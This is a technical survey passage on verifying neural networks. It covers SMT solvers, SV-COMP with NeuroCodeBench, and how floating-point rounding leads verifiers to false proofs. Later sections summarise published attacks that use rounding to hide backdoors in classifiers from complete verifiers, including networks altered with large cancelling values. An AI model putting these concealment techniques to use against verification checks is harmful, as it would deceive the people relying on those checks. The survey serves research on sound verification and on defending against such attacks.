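Guidotti, Pandolfo and Pulina (2023), in *Leveraging Satisfiability Modulo Theory Solvers for Verification of Neural Networks*, tested solvers on networks over the real numbers. The networks predict two temperatures and the torque of an electric motor from nine measurements. The property they checked limits how much the predictions may change when the measurements change slightly. They used SMT-COMP 2022 to help select four solvers, then ran each with its default settings for up to an hour per formula.

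MathSAT solved 29 of the 30 formulas with ReLU networks, followed by cvc5, Z3 and Yices2. The differences were small, since even the worst solver solved 26. Z3 and Yices2 were often faster on the formulas they solved, so a ranking by time might have been different.

The other 60 formulas contain the logistic function or the hyperbolic tangent, which only MathSAT and cvc5 support. cvc5 had won the QF_NRA (nonlinear real arithmetic) logic in SMT-COMP 2022, yet it solved none of these formulas. MathSAT had placed modestly in that competition but solved a few, mostly with the smallest networks. One likely reason is that the QF_NRA ranking is based on formulas with polynomials, while these networks need exponentials. The ranking doesn't fit the ReLU formulas well either, because they are linear apart from the case distinctions.

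Together with the earlier tests by Giacobbe and colleagues, there are three comparisons on network formulas, and they disagree about Yices:

| Comparison | Networks | Most successful solver | Yices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giacobbe and colleagues | MNIST images, 6-bit | Boolector | failed |
| Sena and colleagues | flowers and vowels, 8 to 32 bits | Yices | fastest |
| Guidotti and colleagues | electric motor, real-valued ReLU | MathSAT | solved the fewest |

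The studies used different versions of the solvers, and their networks differ in size as well as arithmetic, so they don't isolate the cause. They suggest that "neural network problems" is too broad a category for choosing a solver. A developer choosing one should test several on a sample of the actual formulas, with the encoding and number format that the verifier will use.

### Why specialised verifiers stay out

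Marabou and α,β-CROWN don't compete in SMT-COMP, although Marabou's predecessor Reluplex grew out of SMT solving. Its developers extended the theory of real numbers with a condition for ReLU. Standard SMT-LIB has no such condition, so a formula has to express ReLU as an if-then-else. A verifier would have to recognise this pattern and reconstruct the layers before it could compute bounds from one layer to the next.

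No rule excludes a verifier that can do this. But it would also be run on the division's other formulas, most of which probably look nothing like a network, and it would score nothing on those it couldn't handle. It could also give wrong answers, since Marabou and α,β-CROWN use floating point, while SMT solvers usually calculate with exact fractions in linear real arithmetic. α,β-CROWN lost first place on SoundnessBench because of a single wrong answer. In SMT-COMP, that error would have ranked it below every error-free solver in the division.

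The competition's format doesn't suit large networks either. The SMT-COMP rules include nothing about graphics processors, which give α,β-CROWN much of its speed. Listing the 138 million parameters of VGGNet16 once, at ten characters each, would take about 1.4 gigabytes of text. A formula encoding the network would be far larger, because a convolutional layer applies the same weights at many positions in the image.

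Some problems can be translated between the two formats. *Neural network based method for solving SMT problems* (Lu, 2025) converts SMT-LIB problems in nonlinear real arithmetic into VNN-LIB so that α,β-CROWN can solve them. α,β-CROWN could then be compared directly with SMT solvers on the same real-valued problems. The comparison would not extend to fixed-point or floating-point formulas, because α,β-CROWN would also have to model their rounding.

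## Verifying network code in C: SV-COMP and NeuroCodeBench

Verifiers for C code already have to model rounding, because C programs calculate with floating-point numbers. These verifiers can check a neural network in the arithmetic it uses when deployed, if someone first writes the network as C code. The Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) has compared such verifiers every year since 2012, and its tasks have included neural networks since the 2024 edition.

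### From a network to a C program

Manino and colleagues convert networks to plain C with onnx2c and keras2c, two existing tools for microcontrollers. The weights become constants, and the layers become loops of multiplications and additions. The C code fixes the number type and the order of operations, so it implements only one of the functions that an ONNX file allows. Another converter could produce code that implements a different one.

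A short main function states the property. For the small network from the first section, whose output must be at least 2.51, it could look like this:

```c
float x1 = __VERIFIER_nondet_float();
float x2 = __VERIFIER_nondet_float();
__VERIFIER_assume(x1 >= 0.7f && x1 <= 0.8f);
__VERIFIER_assume(x2 >= 0.45f && x2 <= 0.55f);
float y = fmaxf(2.0f*x1 - 3.0f*x2, 0.0f) + fmaxf(x1 + 4.0f*x2, 0.0f);
if (y < 2.51f) reach_error();
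```

The first two lines let each input be any float, including infinity and NaN. The assumptions then discard every run in which their conditions are false, including runs with NaN inputs, since any such comparison with NaN is false. If none of the remaining runs can reach the call to `reach_error`, the property holds and the correct answer is "true", which corresponds to UNSAT in VNN-COMP. "False" means that a violation exists and corresponds to SAT.

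If mistaken assumptions rule out every input, a property holds trivially because the program never reaches the error. This happened in two lunar lander instances, where the bounds had lost their exponents and the input region was empty. The expected verdict for one of them was "unsafe", which no correct tool could have confirmed.

### SoftSign, step by step

The first section gave two inputs between which SoftSign, x / (|x| + 1), decreases in 32-bit floating point. One of the C programs by Manino and colleagues tests for this by taking any two finite numbers with x1 ≤ x2 and reporting an error if SoftSign(x2) is smaller than SoftSign(x1).

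Just above 15, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 2^(−20) apart. Just above 16, they are twice as far apart, so adding 1 often forces a rounding. Five consecutive inputs show the effect, with distances in steps of 2^(−20):

| Input, steps above 15 | Rounded denominator, steps above 16 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.9375 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.93750006 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.9375 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.93749994 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.9375 |

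Without rounding, the denominator would be as many steps above 16 as the input is above 15. An odd number of steps lies exactly halfway between two representable numbers, and the standard rule for ties chooses the one whose last bit is 0. One step therefore rounds down to 0, and three steps round up to 4. Each step raises the exact function by only a sixteenth of the gap between neighbouring results, so the rounding of the denominator determines whether the computed result rises or falls. This is why the expected verdict for the C program is "false".

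### How SV-COMP runs and scores its tools

*Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes the current SV-COMP rules. A task consists of a program, a property and the expected verdict, and the 2026 edition had 36,402 tasks in C. SV-COMP's *Benchmark Verification Tasks* lists the networks under "Floats" with other floating-point programs, so verifiers are not ranked separately on networks.

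The developers of each tool submit it with their own settings and choose the categories it enters. The organisers run all tools on identical machines with BenchExec, a program that measures and limits resource use. Each run gets 15 gigabytes of memory, four processing units and 15 minutes of CPU time. A tool that keeps all four units busy therefore uses up its CPU time in less than four minutes.

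A verifier gains 2 points for a correct "true" and 1 for a correct "false", but loses 32 for a wrong "true" and 16 for a wrong "false". Guessing either answer therefore raises its score on average only if the guess is more than 94% likely to be right, almost the same threshold as in VNN-COMP.

SV-COMP also uses witnesses, which are files of evidence that programs called validators can check. The witness for a violation describes a run that reaches the error, and the witness for a proof gives facts about the program that help a validator repeat the proof. In the Floats category, the 2026 rules require witnesses only for violations, since the existing formats and validators can't yet handle proofs about such programs. A "true" for a network therefore counts whenever it matches the expected verdict, and only the penalty discourages guessing. A "false" counts only if a validator confirms the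 witness within 90 seconds of CPU time.

Most validators grew out of software verifiers and may share their weaknesses.

### 912 instances with known verdicts

*NeuroCodeBench* (Manino, Menezes and colleagues, 2023) was the first collection of network code for these tools, with 32 networks and 607 properties. *Automated Repair of AI Code with Large Language Models and Formal Verification* (2024) reports that SV-COMP adopted it in November 2023. NeuroCodeBench 2.0 followed in October 2025 and joined the competition's 2026 edition. Its 912 instances range from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. The property holds in 450 of them ("safe") and fails in 462 ("unsafe"), so a verifier that always gives the same answer is right only about half the time.

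Exhaustive testing supplied the verdict for 211 instances. A 32-bit float has about 4.3 billion possible values, few enough to test them all for a function of one variable. Manino and colleagues also exhaustively tested 16 networks that approximate a polynomial on the interval from −2 to 3. They found the input with the largest error, placed a small interval around it and measured the network's maximum deviation from a straight line there. They then set three limits above this maximum, which the network stays within, and three below it, which the network exceeds.

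Another 370 verdicts follow from how the instances were built. For example, the benchmark's Hopfield networks, which restore corrupted patterns, never lower their output when an input rises, so running them on the lowest and highest allowed inputs bounds the outputs for all inputs in between. Other networks encode logical formulas whose answers are known in advance.

The remaining 331 instances come from two benchmarks in VNN-COMP 2022. Manino and colleagues ran the published counterexamples for the violated properties on the C code and dropped two properties for which no counterexample worked. For the 125 "safe" instances, they had to trust the verdicts of tools that work over the real numbers.

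### Eight software verifiers

Manino and colleagues tested the SV-COMP 2024 versions of eight tools, using their developers' competition settings and the same limits on time, memory and cores. The last column below shows scores calculated from the published counts using SV-COMP's points, assuming validators would have confirmed every correctly reported violation.

| Tool | Correct "safe" | Correct "unsafe" | Wrong "safe" | Wrong "unsafe" | Points |
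|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 0 | 238 |
| CPAchecker | 18 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| 2LS | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| DIVINE | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| UAutomizer | 9 | 27 | 0 | 12 | −147 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 10 | 0 | −247 |
| Pinaka | 44 | 71 | 0 | 82 | −1,153 |
| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 0 | 121 | −1,499 |

CBMC gave 371 correct verdicts, more than twice ESBMC's 162, but it also gave 121 wrong ones, which put it last on points. Pinaka gave 115 correct verdicts and 82 wrong ones. On average, the tools answered 11% of the instances correctly and 3% wrongly.

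Nearly all the wrong verdicts came within the first few seconds, so a longer time limit would not have helped. CBMC's errors were concentrated in the simplest programs, those for mathematical and activation functions, where it reported a violation for 66 of the 86 properties that hold. In these categories, an "unsafe" verdict from CBMC is therefore very weak evidence of a real violation.

All five people who wrote the study work on ESBMC, the tool with the highest score. Two of them, Manino and Cordeiro, also took part in the 2021 comparison of ESBMC with Marabou and Neurify. To limit the conflict of interest, the team treated ESBMC as an external tool and used the archived competition version unchanged. They also published its failures, including those described below. These steps rule out last-minute tuning of ESBMC, but the developers of one competitor still chose the instances. Because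 the benchmark and results are public, others could add categories to check for bias.

Using each team's own settings avoids handicapping rival tools, but it has drawbacks. CPAchecker stopped with an error on 318 instances. Some of these call `memset`, a standard function that fills a block of memory, and the error message named the option that would have enabled support for it. CPAchecker won SV-COMP's 2026 ranking for the group of categories that includes Floats, yet it solved no complete network in this study. Networks have little influence on that ranking because the group contains 14,375 tasks.

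### Single layers and whole networks

Most of the correct verdicts concern parts of networks. In this table, the numbers in brackets are wrong verdicts:

| Category | Instances | CBMC | ESBMC | Average tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural layers | 86 | 69 (7) | 72 | 42% (4%) |
| Activation functions | 57 | 23 (33) | 27 | 25% (16%) |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 22 (33) | 25 | 16% (14%) |
| Lipschitz-bounded networks | 108 | 55 | 16 | 9.8% |
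| Networks from logical formulas | 96 | 41 (24) | 16 | 7.6% (4.4%) |
| Polynomial approximation | 96 | 45 | 6 | 6.6% |
| Hopfield networks | 80 | 36 (24) | 0 | 5.9% (3.8%) |
| Reinforcement learning | 296 | 80 | 0 | 3% |
| Probability density | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The last two categories come from VNN-COMP, where the tools had together settled every instance over the real numbers. CBMC was the only tool to solve any of the C versions, and it solved 80 of 331.

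ESBMC is limited to very small networks. Among the networks built from logical formulas, it solved all 12 instances with five input variables, which have at most 322 parameters, but only four larger instances. By comparison, an ACAS Xu network has 13,305 parameters. ESBMC found violations more easily than proofs. In the Lipschitz-bounded category, where the networks limit how fast their outputs can change, every instance it solved beyond the smallest layer width was a violation.

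These results don't show how much harder floating point makes verification, because software verifiers also lack methods specialised for neural networks. They are built for device drivers and similar code, without the linear bounds that let VNN-COMP tools treat a layer as a whole, and would probably do badly on large networks even if they didn't have to model rounding. Manino and colleagues want to adapt linear bounds and branch and bound to floating-point code. Until someone does, comparisons between the two kinds of tool will have the same problem.

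### Supplying the missing mathematics

Many of the errors come from calls to C's mathematical library, which provides functions such as exp and tanh. The C standard of 1999 leaves the accuracy of these functions to each implementation, so the same C file can still give different results under different implementations. CBMC usually lets such a call return any number, sometimes within a sensible range such as −1 to 1 for the cosine. A tool that does this could pick different values for cos(1) and cos(−1) and report that the cosine is not symmetric.

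Manino and colleagues tried to fix this by adding the source code of the functions to each program. They used two libraries, MUSL and CORE-MATH. The table gives correct verdicts on all 912 instances, with wrong ones in brackets:

| Tool | No library code | MUSL | CORE-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 (121) | 354 (25) | 375 (69) |
| ESBMC | 162 (0) | 147 (3) | 131 (0) |
| Pinaka | 115 (82) | 123 (5) | 112 (24) |
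| PeSCo | 49 (10) | 46 (45) | 48 (10) |
| CPAchecker | 37 (0) | 46 (17) | 39 (0) |
| UAutomizer | 36 (12) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

The study's abstract reports "no visible improvements", which is fair for the number of solved instances but understates the effect on errors. With MUSL, CBMC gave 17 fewer correct verdicts and 96 fewer wrong ones, which would raise its points from −1,499 to 29. Most of its 25 remaining errors are probably on the networks built from logical formulas, where it made 24 errors without the library code. Those networks use only ReLUs and call none of these functions.

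Other tools did worse with the added code. ESBMC already uses parts of MUSL internally, so it gained little and had more code to analyse. UAutomizer no longer reached a verdict on any instance, even on programs that never call the added functions. The best way to handle the library depends on the tool, which is a reason to leave that choice to the tool's developers.

### What happens when developers can see the benchmark

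SV-COMP publishes its tasks and expected verdicts in advance. During a training phase, developers submit new versions of their tools as often as they like, see the results on the competition's tasks, and fix the tools or report faulty tasks. The organisers freeze the tasks about two weeks before this phase ends. In 2026 the training phase took 7.5 million verification runs, about seven times as many as the final evaluation. In NeuroCodeBench, even the file names contain the expected verdict, as in `softsign_2_unsafe.c`.

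SV-COMP makes its programs public in advance because C has so many special cases that a contest with unseen programs would partly measure which tools happen to support those cases. Openness also improves the tasks. While preparing for the 2024 edition, the SV-COMP community found faults in nine NeuroCodeBench instances, including the two with empty regions, and Manino and colleagues found a fault in one more.

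In 2023, all six tools that Manino and colleagues tried on the first version of NeuroCodeBench gave many wrong verdicts. Most of these errors were gone from the official 2024 results on the same benchmark, and several developers confirmed informally that they had fixed them because of the benchmark. The 2023 runs had only two cores and 6 gigabytes of memory, less than the competition allows, but extra resources alone are unlikely to have corrected so many wrong verdicts.

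ESBMC's history shows what such a repair can involve. Manino and colleagues ran its archived competition versions on NeuroCodeBench 2.0. The points again follow SV-COMP's scoring:

| ESBMC version | Correct | Wrong | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 211 | 115 | −2,054 |
| 2022 | 421 | 315 | −8,013 |
| 2023 | 436 | 295 | −7,299 |
| 2024 | 162 | 0 | 238 |
| 2025 | 231 | 10 | 45 |
| 2026 | 114 | 0 | 173 |

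In 2022 and 2023, a faulty implementation of k-induction, a method for proving properties of loops, caused ESBMC to report far too many programs as safe. Its developers discovered the fault only after the first NeuroCodeBench appeared, although ESBMC had competed on thousands of other tasks. After the repair, incorrect verdicts fell from 295 to zero and correct verdicts from 436 to 162. Many of the earlier correct verdicts were presumably lucky, since a tool that reports almost every program as safe is right about most of the safe ones.

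Something similar happened when version 2.0 joined the competition. Between 2025 and 2026, ESBMC's errors fell from ten to zero and its correct verdicts from 231 to 114. Manino and colleagues call this a drop in performance, but it is an improvement under SV-COMP's scoring, because all ten errors were wrong proofs, and SV-COMP deducts 32 points for each. Such penalties give developers who can see their tool's errors a strong incentive to make it give up more often. This incentive may not fully explain the 2026 results, and ESBMC is only one tool.

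A more serious worry is that developers fix the published instances without fixing the underlying fault. The eight-tool study is a partial test of this, because it used 2024 versions of the tools, which had competed on the first NeuroCodeBench but not on the 305 instances added in version 2.0. ESBMC passed, with at least 90 correct verdicts on the new instances and no errors. All ten of PeSCo's wrong proofs were on networks built from logical formulas, a new category. Publishing instances also doesn't guarantee that developers will fix the faults they reveal, since at least 61 of CBMC's errors were on instances that had been public before the 2024 edition.

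Other competitions have kept part of the test secret. Under the *Rules for the MCC'2018*, the Model Checking Contest kept newly selected models confidential until all tools had been submitted. RERS, a challenge in which participants submit answers instead of tools, publishes the problems but withholds the solutions. SV-COMP could use both public and secret tests for networks. A program generates the logical formulas at random with known answers, so the organisers could publish one set for training and generate another after the tool deadline.

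## How often the arithmetic changes the verdict

Rounding can change the verdict on almost any network if someone searches hard enough for a suitable input. This doesn't establish how often it does so on networks that weren't built to mislead a verifier. Manino and colleagues write that rounding differences are large enough to invalidate many safety proofs, but the works they cite for this are the same two they cite for deliberate attacks.

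### Attacks on proofs about ordinary networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns a robustness property into an integer program and solves it with Gurobi. They trained two small convolutional networks, one for MNIST digits and one for CIFAR-10 photographs, and searched for images on which MIPVerify's proof only just succeeds. They did nothing to make the networks themselves easier to attack.

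A continuity argument shows that such images exist. Consider the smallest lead that a given class has over its rivals anywhere in an image's allowed region. This lead is positive for an image that the network robustly assigns to the class and negative for an image of another class. If the first image gradually turns into the second, the lead passes through every value in between, including one billionth. At that point the network is still robust in exact arithmetic, but an error of a few billionths in the running program can change the class.

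To find such an image, Jia and Rinard darkened a test image until MIPVerify could barely prove it robust. They then used MIPVerify to find the image in the allowed region that comes closest to changing class. From there, they made random changes of up to 0.0000002 per pixel and kept those that reduced the correct class's lead. They stopped when the program misclassified the image or after 1,000 rounds. Such changes help because they alter the rounding errors erratically, even when no ReLU switches on or off.

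They repeated this for 32 images from each dataset and five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch. The attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases:

| Method of computing convolutions | MNIST (of 32) | CIFAR-10 (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, PyTorch's default | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics processor, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics processor, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
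| Graphics processor, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd algorithm rearranges a convolution to make it faster, but its rounding errors are larger. With the same weights and starting images, it produced more than three times as many false proofs as either of the other methods on graphics processors.

The figure of 82 in 320 is the attack's success rate, not MIPVerify's usual error rate, because the authors had moved every image toward the limit of what MIPVerify could prove. They attribute many of the attack's failures to MIPVerify timeouts, which kept the search from getting close enough to that limit, so the attack might have succeeded more often against a faster verifier.

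Verifiers with looser bounds are harder to attack this way. CROWN, which is incomplete, proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened ones. Its loose bounds require a larger lead than the darkened images have.

Murray tested whether such imprecision is enough to rule out false proofs in a certifier by Tobler and colleagues. The certifier uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit L on how fast a class's lead can shrink as the input moves. It certifies an image as robust up to a distance ε if the lead is greater than L × ε. Tobler and colleagues formally verified the certifier, and it calculates in exact fractions, so any false certificate must come from rounding in the network. Murray found 30 false certificates for each of three ordinary image classifiers, but only at distances between 0.00000004 and 0.000002, while the standard distances for these networks are 0.141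 to 0.3. When the same networks ran in 16-bit floating point, false certificates appeared at distances of up to 0.009.

### Networks built to mislead

An attacker who controls the weights can do far more damage, for example by creating large intermediate values that cancel in exact arithmetic. Over the reals, (2^24 + s) − 2^24 equals s, but in 32-bit floating point it equals 0 if s is 0.9 and 2 if s is 1.1.

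In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) used rounding errors to hide backdoors from MIPVerify, a complete verifier. A backdoor makes a network misbehave on inputs that contain a trigger. MIPVerify reported that the network was robust around such inputs because it did not model the network's arithmetic exactly.

Jia and Rinard also built a network that CROWN verifies incorrectly. The network has two classes. One has a constant score of 0.0000001, and the other's score is the output of a single ReLU neuron. In exact arithmetic, the neuron's input never rises above 0 in the chosen region, so the constant score is always higher. CROWN proves this after merging several layers into one, which changes the rounding. When the network runs, rounding errors from the separate layers can push the neuron's output above the constant. Jia and Rinard found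 inputs that do this for all five convolution methods. They note that an attacker could make the scores look normal by multiplying them by ten million and clipping them to between −2 and 2.

Murray altered the three image classifiers in a similar way. In the MNIST network, this meant adding one million to every neuron of the last hidden layer and correcting for it in the output layer. Near one million, 32-bit floating-point numbers are 1/16 apart, so the hidden values lose most of their fractional part. Accuracy hardly changed, falling from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found a nearby image that the program classifies differently, so the certificates were false. The Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 versions, with larger constants, had 204 and 370 false certificates, or 2.5% and 7.9% of those issued. All the certificates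 were for unmodified test images at the standard distances.

Attacks like these matter when someone uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted source, which is the case Jia and Rinard describe. The attacks don't show that ordinary training produces networks that fool a verifier.

### Bounding the exact output or the computed one

In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity planted backdoors that respond to the machine instead of the input. According to Murray, the trigger can be the order of additions or the precision of the arithmetic. A network could therefore behave well on the computer used for testing and badly on the one where it is deployed.

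This work distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the network's exact output, even though the verifier itself calculates in floating point. It is practically sound if its bounds contain the output that the deployed program computes. Theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness, as the sum from the first section, 16,777,216 + 1 + 1, shows. Suppose that a verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up:

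| Order of additions | Verifier's lower bound | Verifier's upper bound | Program's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two 1s first | 16,777,218 | 16,777,218 | 16,777,218 |
| Left to right | 16,777,216 | 16,777,220 | 16,777,216 |

Both pairs of bounds contain the exact answer, 16,777,218. But if the verifier adds the two 1s first and the program adds from left to right, the program's result lies outside the verifier's bounds. A more precise verifier would not help, because even with exact fractions, both its bounds would be 16,777,218 in either order, which still excludes the program's result.

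Many verifiers do not guarantee even theoretical soundness. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA, NeVer2 and NNV assume real arithmetic both for the network and for their own calculations. All seven have competed in VNN-COMP. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, by Tsao and Talbot, also describes a significant gap between the soundness of verification methods in theory and in their floating-point implementations.

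### Ordinary networks in 32-bit floating point

Murray's search on the unaltered image classifiers is the best available test of how often rounding produces false proofs in practice. For each of the about 22,500 test images that the certifier had certified at the standard distance, Murray looked for a nearby image that the 32-bit program classifies differently, and found none. The search followed the gradient for 200 steps from each of five starting points and considered only images with ordinary 8-bit pixel values.

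An unsuccessful search doesn't prove that no such images exist. The result may also make other verifiers look more reliable than they are. Because Lipschitz bounds are loose, the certifier approves only images whose top class leads by more than robustness requires, whereas a complete verifier also proves properties that barely hold. Still, the same search found hundreds of violations in the altered networks, so it can find false certificates when rounding errors are large.

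Manino and colleagues replayed the published VNN-COMP counterexamples on their C code to test whether known violations remain when the arithmetic changes. Of 208 violated properties in two benchmarks, 206 still had at least one working counterexample. For the other two properties, all the counterexamples failed, five for one and six for the other.

At most two of the 208 verdicts therefore changed, or about 1%. The number could be lower because the C versions of those two networks may violate the property at some other input. Both cases come from the benchmark on probability densities, which had 15 violated properties. All 193 violations in the reinforcement learning benchmark also occurred in the C versions. This suggests the rate depends heavily on the benchmark.

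Counterexamples are also more likely than proofs to remain valid when the arithmetic changes. Many tools find them by running the network in floating point, so the violation already occurs in at least one version of that arithmetic. The replay provides no information about the 125 proved properties, whose verdicts Manino and colleagues accepted without checking.

### Verdicts at different numbers of bits

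Rounding has a much larger effect on networks with few bits. Giacobbe and colleagues had already shown that a network can gain and lose robustness as the number of bits increases. Sena and colleagues examined this at nearly every word length on their small flower and vowel networks, checking 27 properties of the flower network at 6 to 32 bits and 25 properties of the vowel network at 7 to 32 bits.

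Of these 52 properties, 17 hold at some word lengths and fail at others. Another nine appear in the authors' tables of differing outcomes only because some runs timed out. Nearly all the real changes involve short words:

| Word lengths compared | Flower properties that change (of 27) | Vowel properties that change (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 7 |
| 8 to 32 bits | 4 | 6 |
| 10 to 32 bits | 3 | 2 |
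| 12 to 32 bits | 1 | 1 |
| 14 to 32 bits | 1 | 0 |

The shortest words are extreme cases. The flower network needs six bits for the sign and whole part, so a 6-bit word has none left for the fraction. Every weight becomes a whole number, and the inputs, which lie between 0 and 1, become 0 or 1. All 27 properties hold at this length, probably because so little of the original network is left.

Overflow, as well as rounding, may explain some of the changed verdicts at 8 bits. Sena and colleagues mention ⟨4, 4⟩ as an example of a coarse format, and their 8-bit counterexamples appear to use it. The largest value this format can represent is just under 8, but values in the flower network can reach 23.3 and those in the vowel network 53.9, so they could overflow if the 8-bit verdicts also used it.

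The only verdict that still changes above 14 bits is for the property with the largest region around the setosa flower, which oddly fails at every length from 8 to 31 bits and then holds at 32. This doesn't seem to be a misprint, because a separate table gives nine failures for the flower network at 8, 16 and 32 bits combined, and the numbers match only if this property holds at 32 bits. The paper doesn't explain the change.

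They suggest that verdicts change for properties close to the limit of the network's robustness. Near that limit, a small error is enough to decide the verdict. The region sizes are consistent with this. For the flower network, the regions tested ranged from 1% to 50% of each input's range, and no verdict changed for a region of 10% or less, where the properties hold by a wide margin. For the vowel network, all seven changes came at the three smallest of the five region sizes. At the two largest, no run found that a property holds, so these regions are probably well past the limit.

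Approximating the activation functions differently can also change the verdict. Sena and colleagues compared look-up tables accurate to one and to two decimal places, and one of 156 verdicts changed, from "fails" to "holds". The networks are tiny, so the experiments don't show how often verdicts would change in networks of practical size, where errors accumulate over longer sums and more layers.

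### Why the figures cannot be pooled

The results so far range from no changes at all to about a third of the cases:

| Test | Cases | How the cases were chosen | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and Rinard | 320 pairs of an image and a convolution method | images darkened until the proof barely succeeded | 82 |
| Murray, ordinary networks | about 22,500 certified images | all certified test images | none found |
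| Murray, altered networks | about 22,000 certified images | all certified test images | at least 598 |
| Manino and colleagues | 208 violated properties | two competition benchmarks | at most 2 |
| Sena and colleagues | 52 properties | regions of increasing size, at 26 or 27 word lengths | 17 |

Averaging these numbers would be meaningless because the studies measured different things. Jia and Rinard looked for violations of properties that had been proved, as did Murray, while Manino and colleagues started with violations and checked whether they survived. Sena and colleagues compared fixed-point formats and counted a property if its verdict differed between any of them, so testing more formats could have raised their count. The choice of cases also matters at least as much as the arithmetic. Some images had been moved to the edge of what could be proved, while others were ordinary test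 images, most of which the certifier approved by more than the required margin.

A proper estimate of how often the arithmetic changes the verdict would require two verdicts on every instance of a benchmark, one over the real numbers and one for a specified program. Today's tools can't provide both for most networks, as the software verifiers' results on NeuroCodeBench showed.

### Verifiers that account for rounding

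The simplest protection is to round lower bounds down and upper bounds up, as PyRAT does. This outward rounding guarantees theoretical soundness. It also covers the program's rounding if the verifier performs the same operations in the same order and number format, because rounding to nearest never gives a result below rounding down or above rounding up. It may not cover the program's rounding if the verifier merges layers or the program adds in a different order, as in the sum above. Jia and Rinard therefore recommend that developers state which implementations their proofs cover.

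ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich, also allows for rounding in the network itself, but this allowance can grow so large that hardly any proof succeeds. Murray ran ERAN's GPU version on five networks in 32-bit arithmetic. On four of them, it proved robustness for at most 0.02% of correctly classified test images, compared with 41% to 74% when it ignored the network's rounding. A more lenient calculation that Murray designed to favour ERAN still lost most of the proofs on three networks.

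Murray's own method keeps the Lipschitz certificate and subtracts a bound on the rounding error. An image is certified if

lead − L × ε − E > 0

where the lead is the one the program computes. E covers the rounding errors at the image itself and at every input within the distance ε. To calculate it, the method goes through the network layer by layer. Each layer can amplify the error it receives, and it adds new error in proportion to the size of its values. As in the first section, the error in a sum of n products is at most about n × u times the sum of their sizes, with u = 2^(−24) in 32-bit arithmetic. The first layer of the CIFAR-10 network has 3,072 inputs, so this factor is about 0.0002. In 16-bit arithmetic, u is 2^(−11) and the factor is 1.5, so the possible error is larger than the values themselves. Murray's certifier proves nothing in that format.

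The bound holds for any order of additions within a sum, although the computer-checked proof covers only one order. The bound does not cover Winograd convolutions, operations that hardware fuses, or reduced-precision accelerators. It also assumes that the program keeps very small results, whereas TensorFlow replaces them with zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Murray extends the theory to programs that replace them with zero, but without a computer-checked proof.

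How many certificates this costs depends on the network. The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic and used measurements from that run to tighten the bound:

| Dataset | Ignoring rounding | Worst-case bound | Bound with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
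| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

On CIFAR-10, the worst-case bound removes 2,722 of 4,612 certificates, though Murray's search found no violation for any of them. CIFAR-10 images have many pixels and the certified distance is small, so the possible rounding error is large compared with the change the certificate allows. The 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses only about one percentage point.

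Shifu Yang and colleagues included rounding in integer programming with FMIPVerify, presented in *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP* (2024). Murray describes it as integer programming over intervals of real numbers, and notes that its tests used images of only 7 by 7 pixels and networks about a tenth the size of Murray's. Jia and Rinard had suggested a similar approach in 2020, with both the solver and the program that prepares its input rounding conservatively. They warned that the resulting proof would depend on how the network's software calculates, so a change to Winograd convolutions or a shorter number format could invalidate it. The order of additions is covered only as far as the error intervals allow for it.

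Jia and Rinard also propose changing the network so that rounding errors disappear. If all weights and all values passed between layers are multiples of 1/16, every exact sum of products is a multiple of 1/256. If the program's error is always less than 1/512, rounding its result to the nearest multiple of 1/256 recovers the exact sum, regardless of the machine or the order of additions. However, the network is now quantized, and the verifier has to model the steps that round values to multiples of 1/16.

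### Whether a small margin is enough

Developers of exact-arithmetic tools can reply that a small margin would cover ordinary rounding errors, which are tiny. A user could verify robustness for input changes of up to 0.1 but claim it only up to 0.09999, or require the winning class to lead by at least 0.001.

The evidence for ordinary networks in 32-bit arithmetic mostly supports this. In all of Jia and Rinard's successful attacks on MIPVerify, the lead was at most 0.00032 before the random changes began, so requiring a lead of 0.001 would probably have stopped them. Murray's false certificates for ordinary networks appeared only at distances of up to 0.000002. Sena and colleagues' fixed-point results also fit if, as they suggest, the properties whose verdicts changed were close to the limit of the network's robustness.

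Jia and Rinard reject fixed margins because they guarantee nothing. Multiplying a network's scores by a constant also multiplies the lead, so a lead of 0.001 has no fixed meaning. Murray's altered networks are a stronger counterexample because they have the same Lipschitz constants as the originals and nearly the same leads. A fixed margin large enough for the originals could therefore fail for the altered versions, and a verifier that works only over the reals can't distinguish the two. A margin chosen for 32-bit arithmetic may also be far too small for 16-bit or 8-bit programs.

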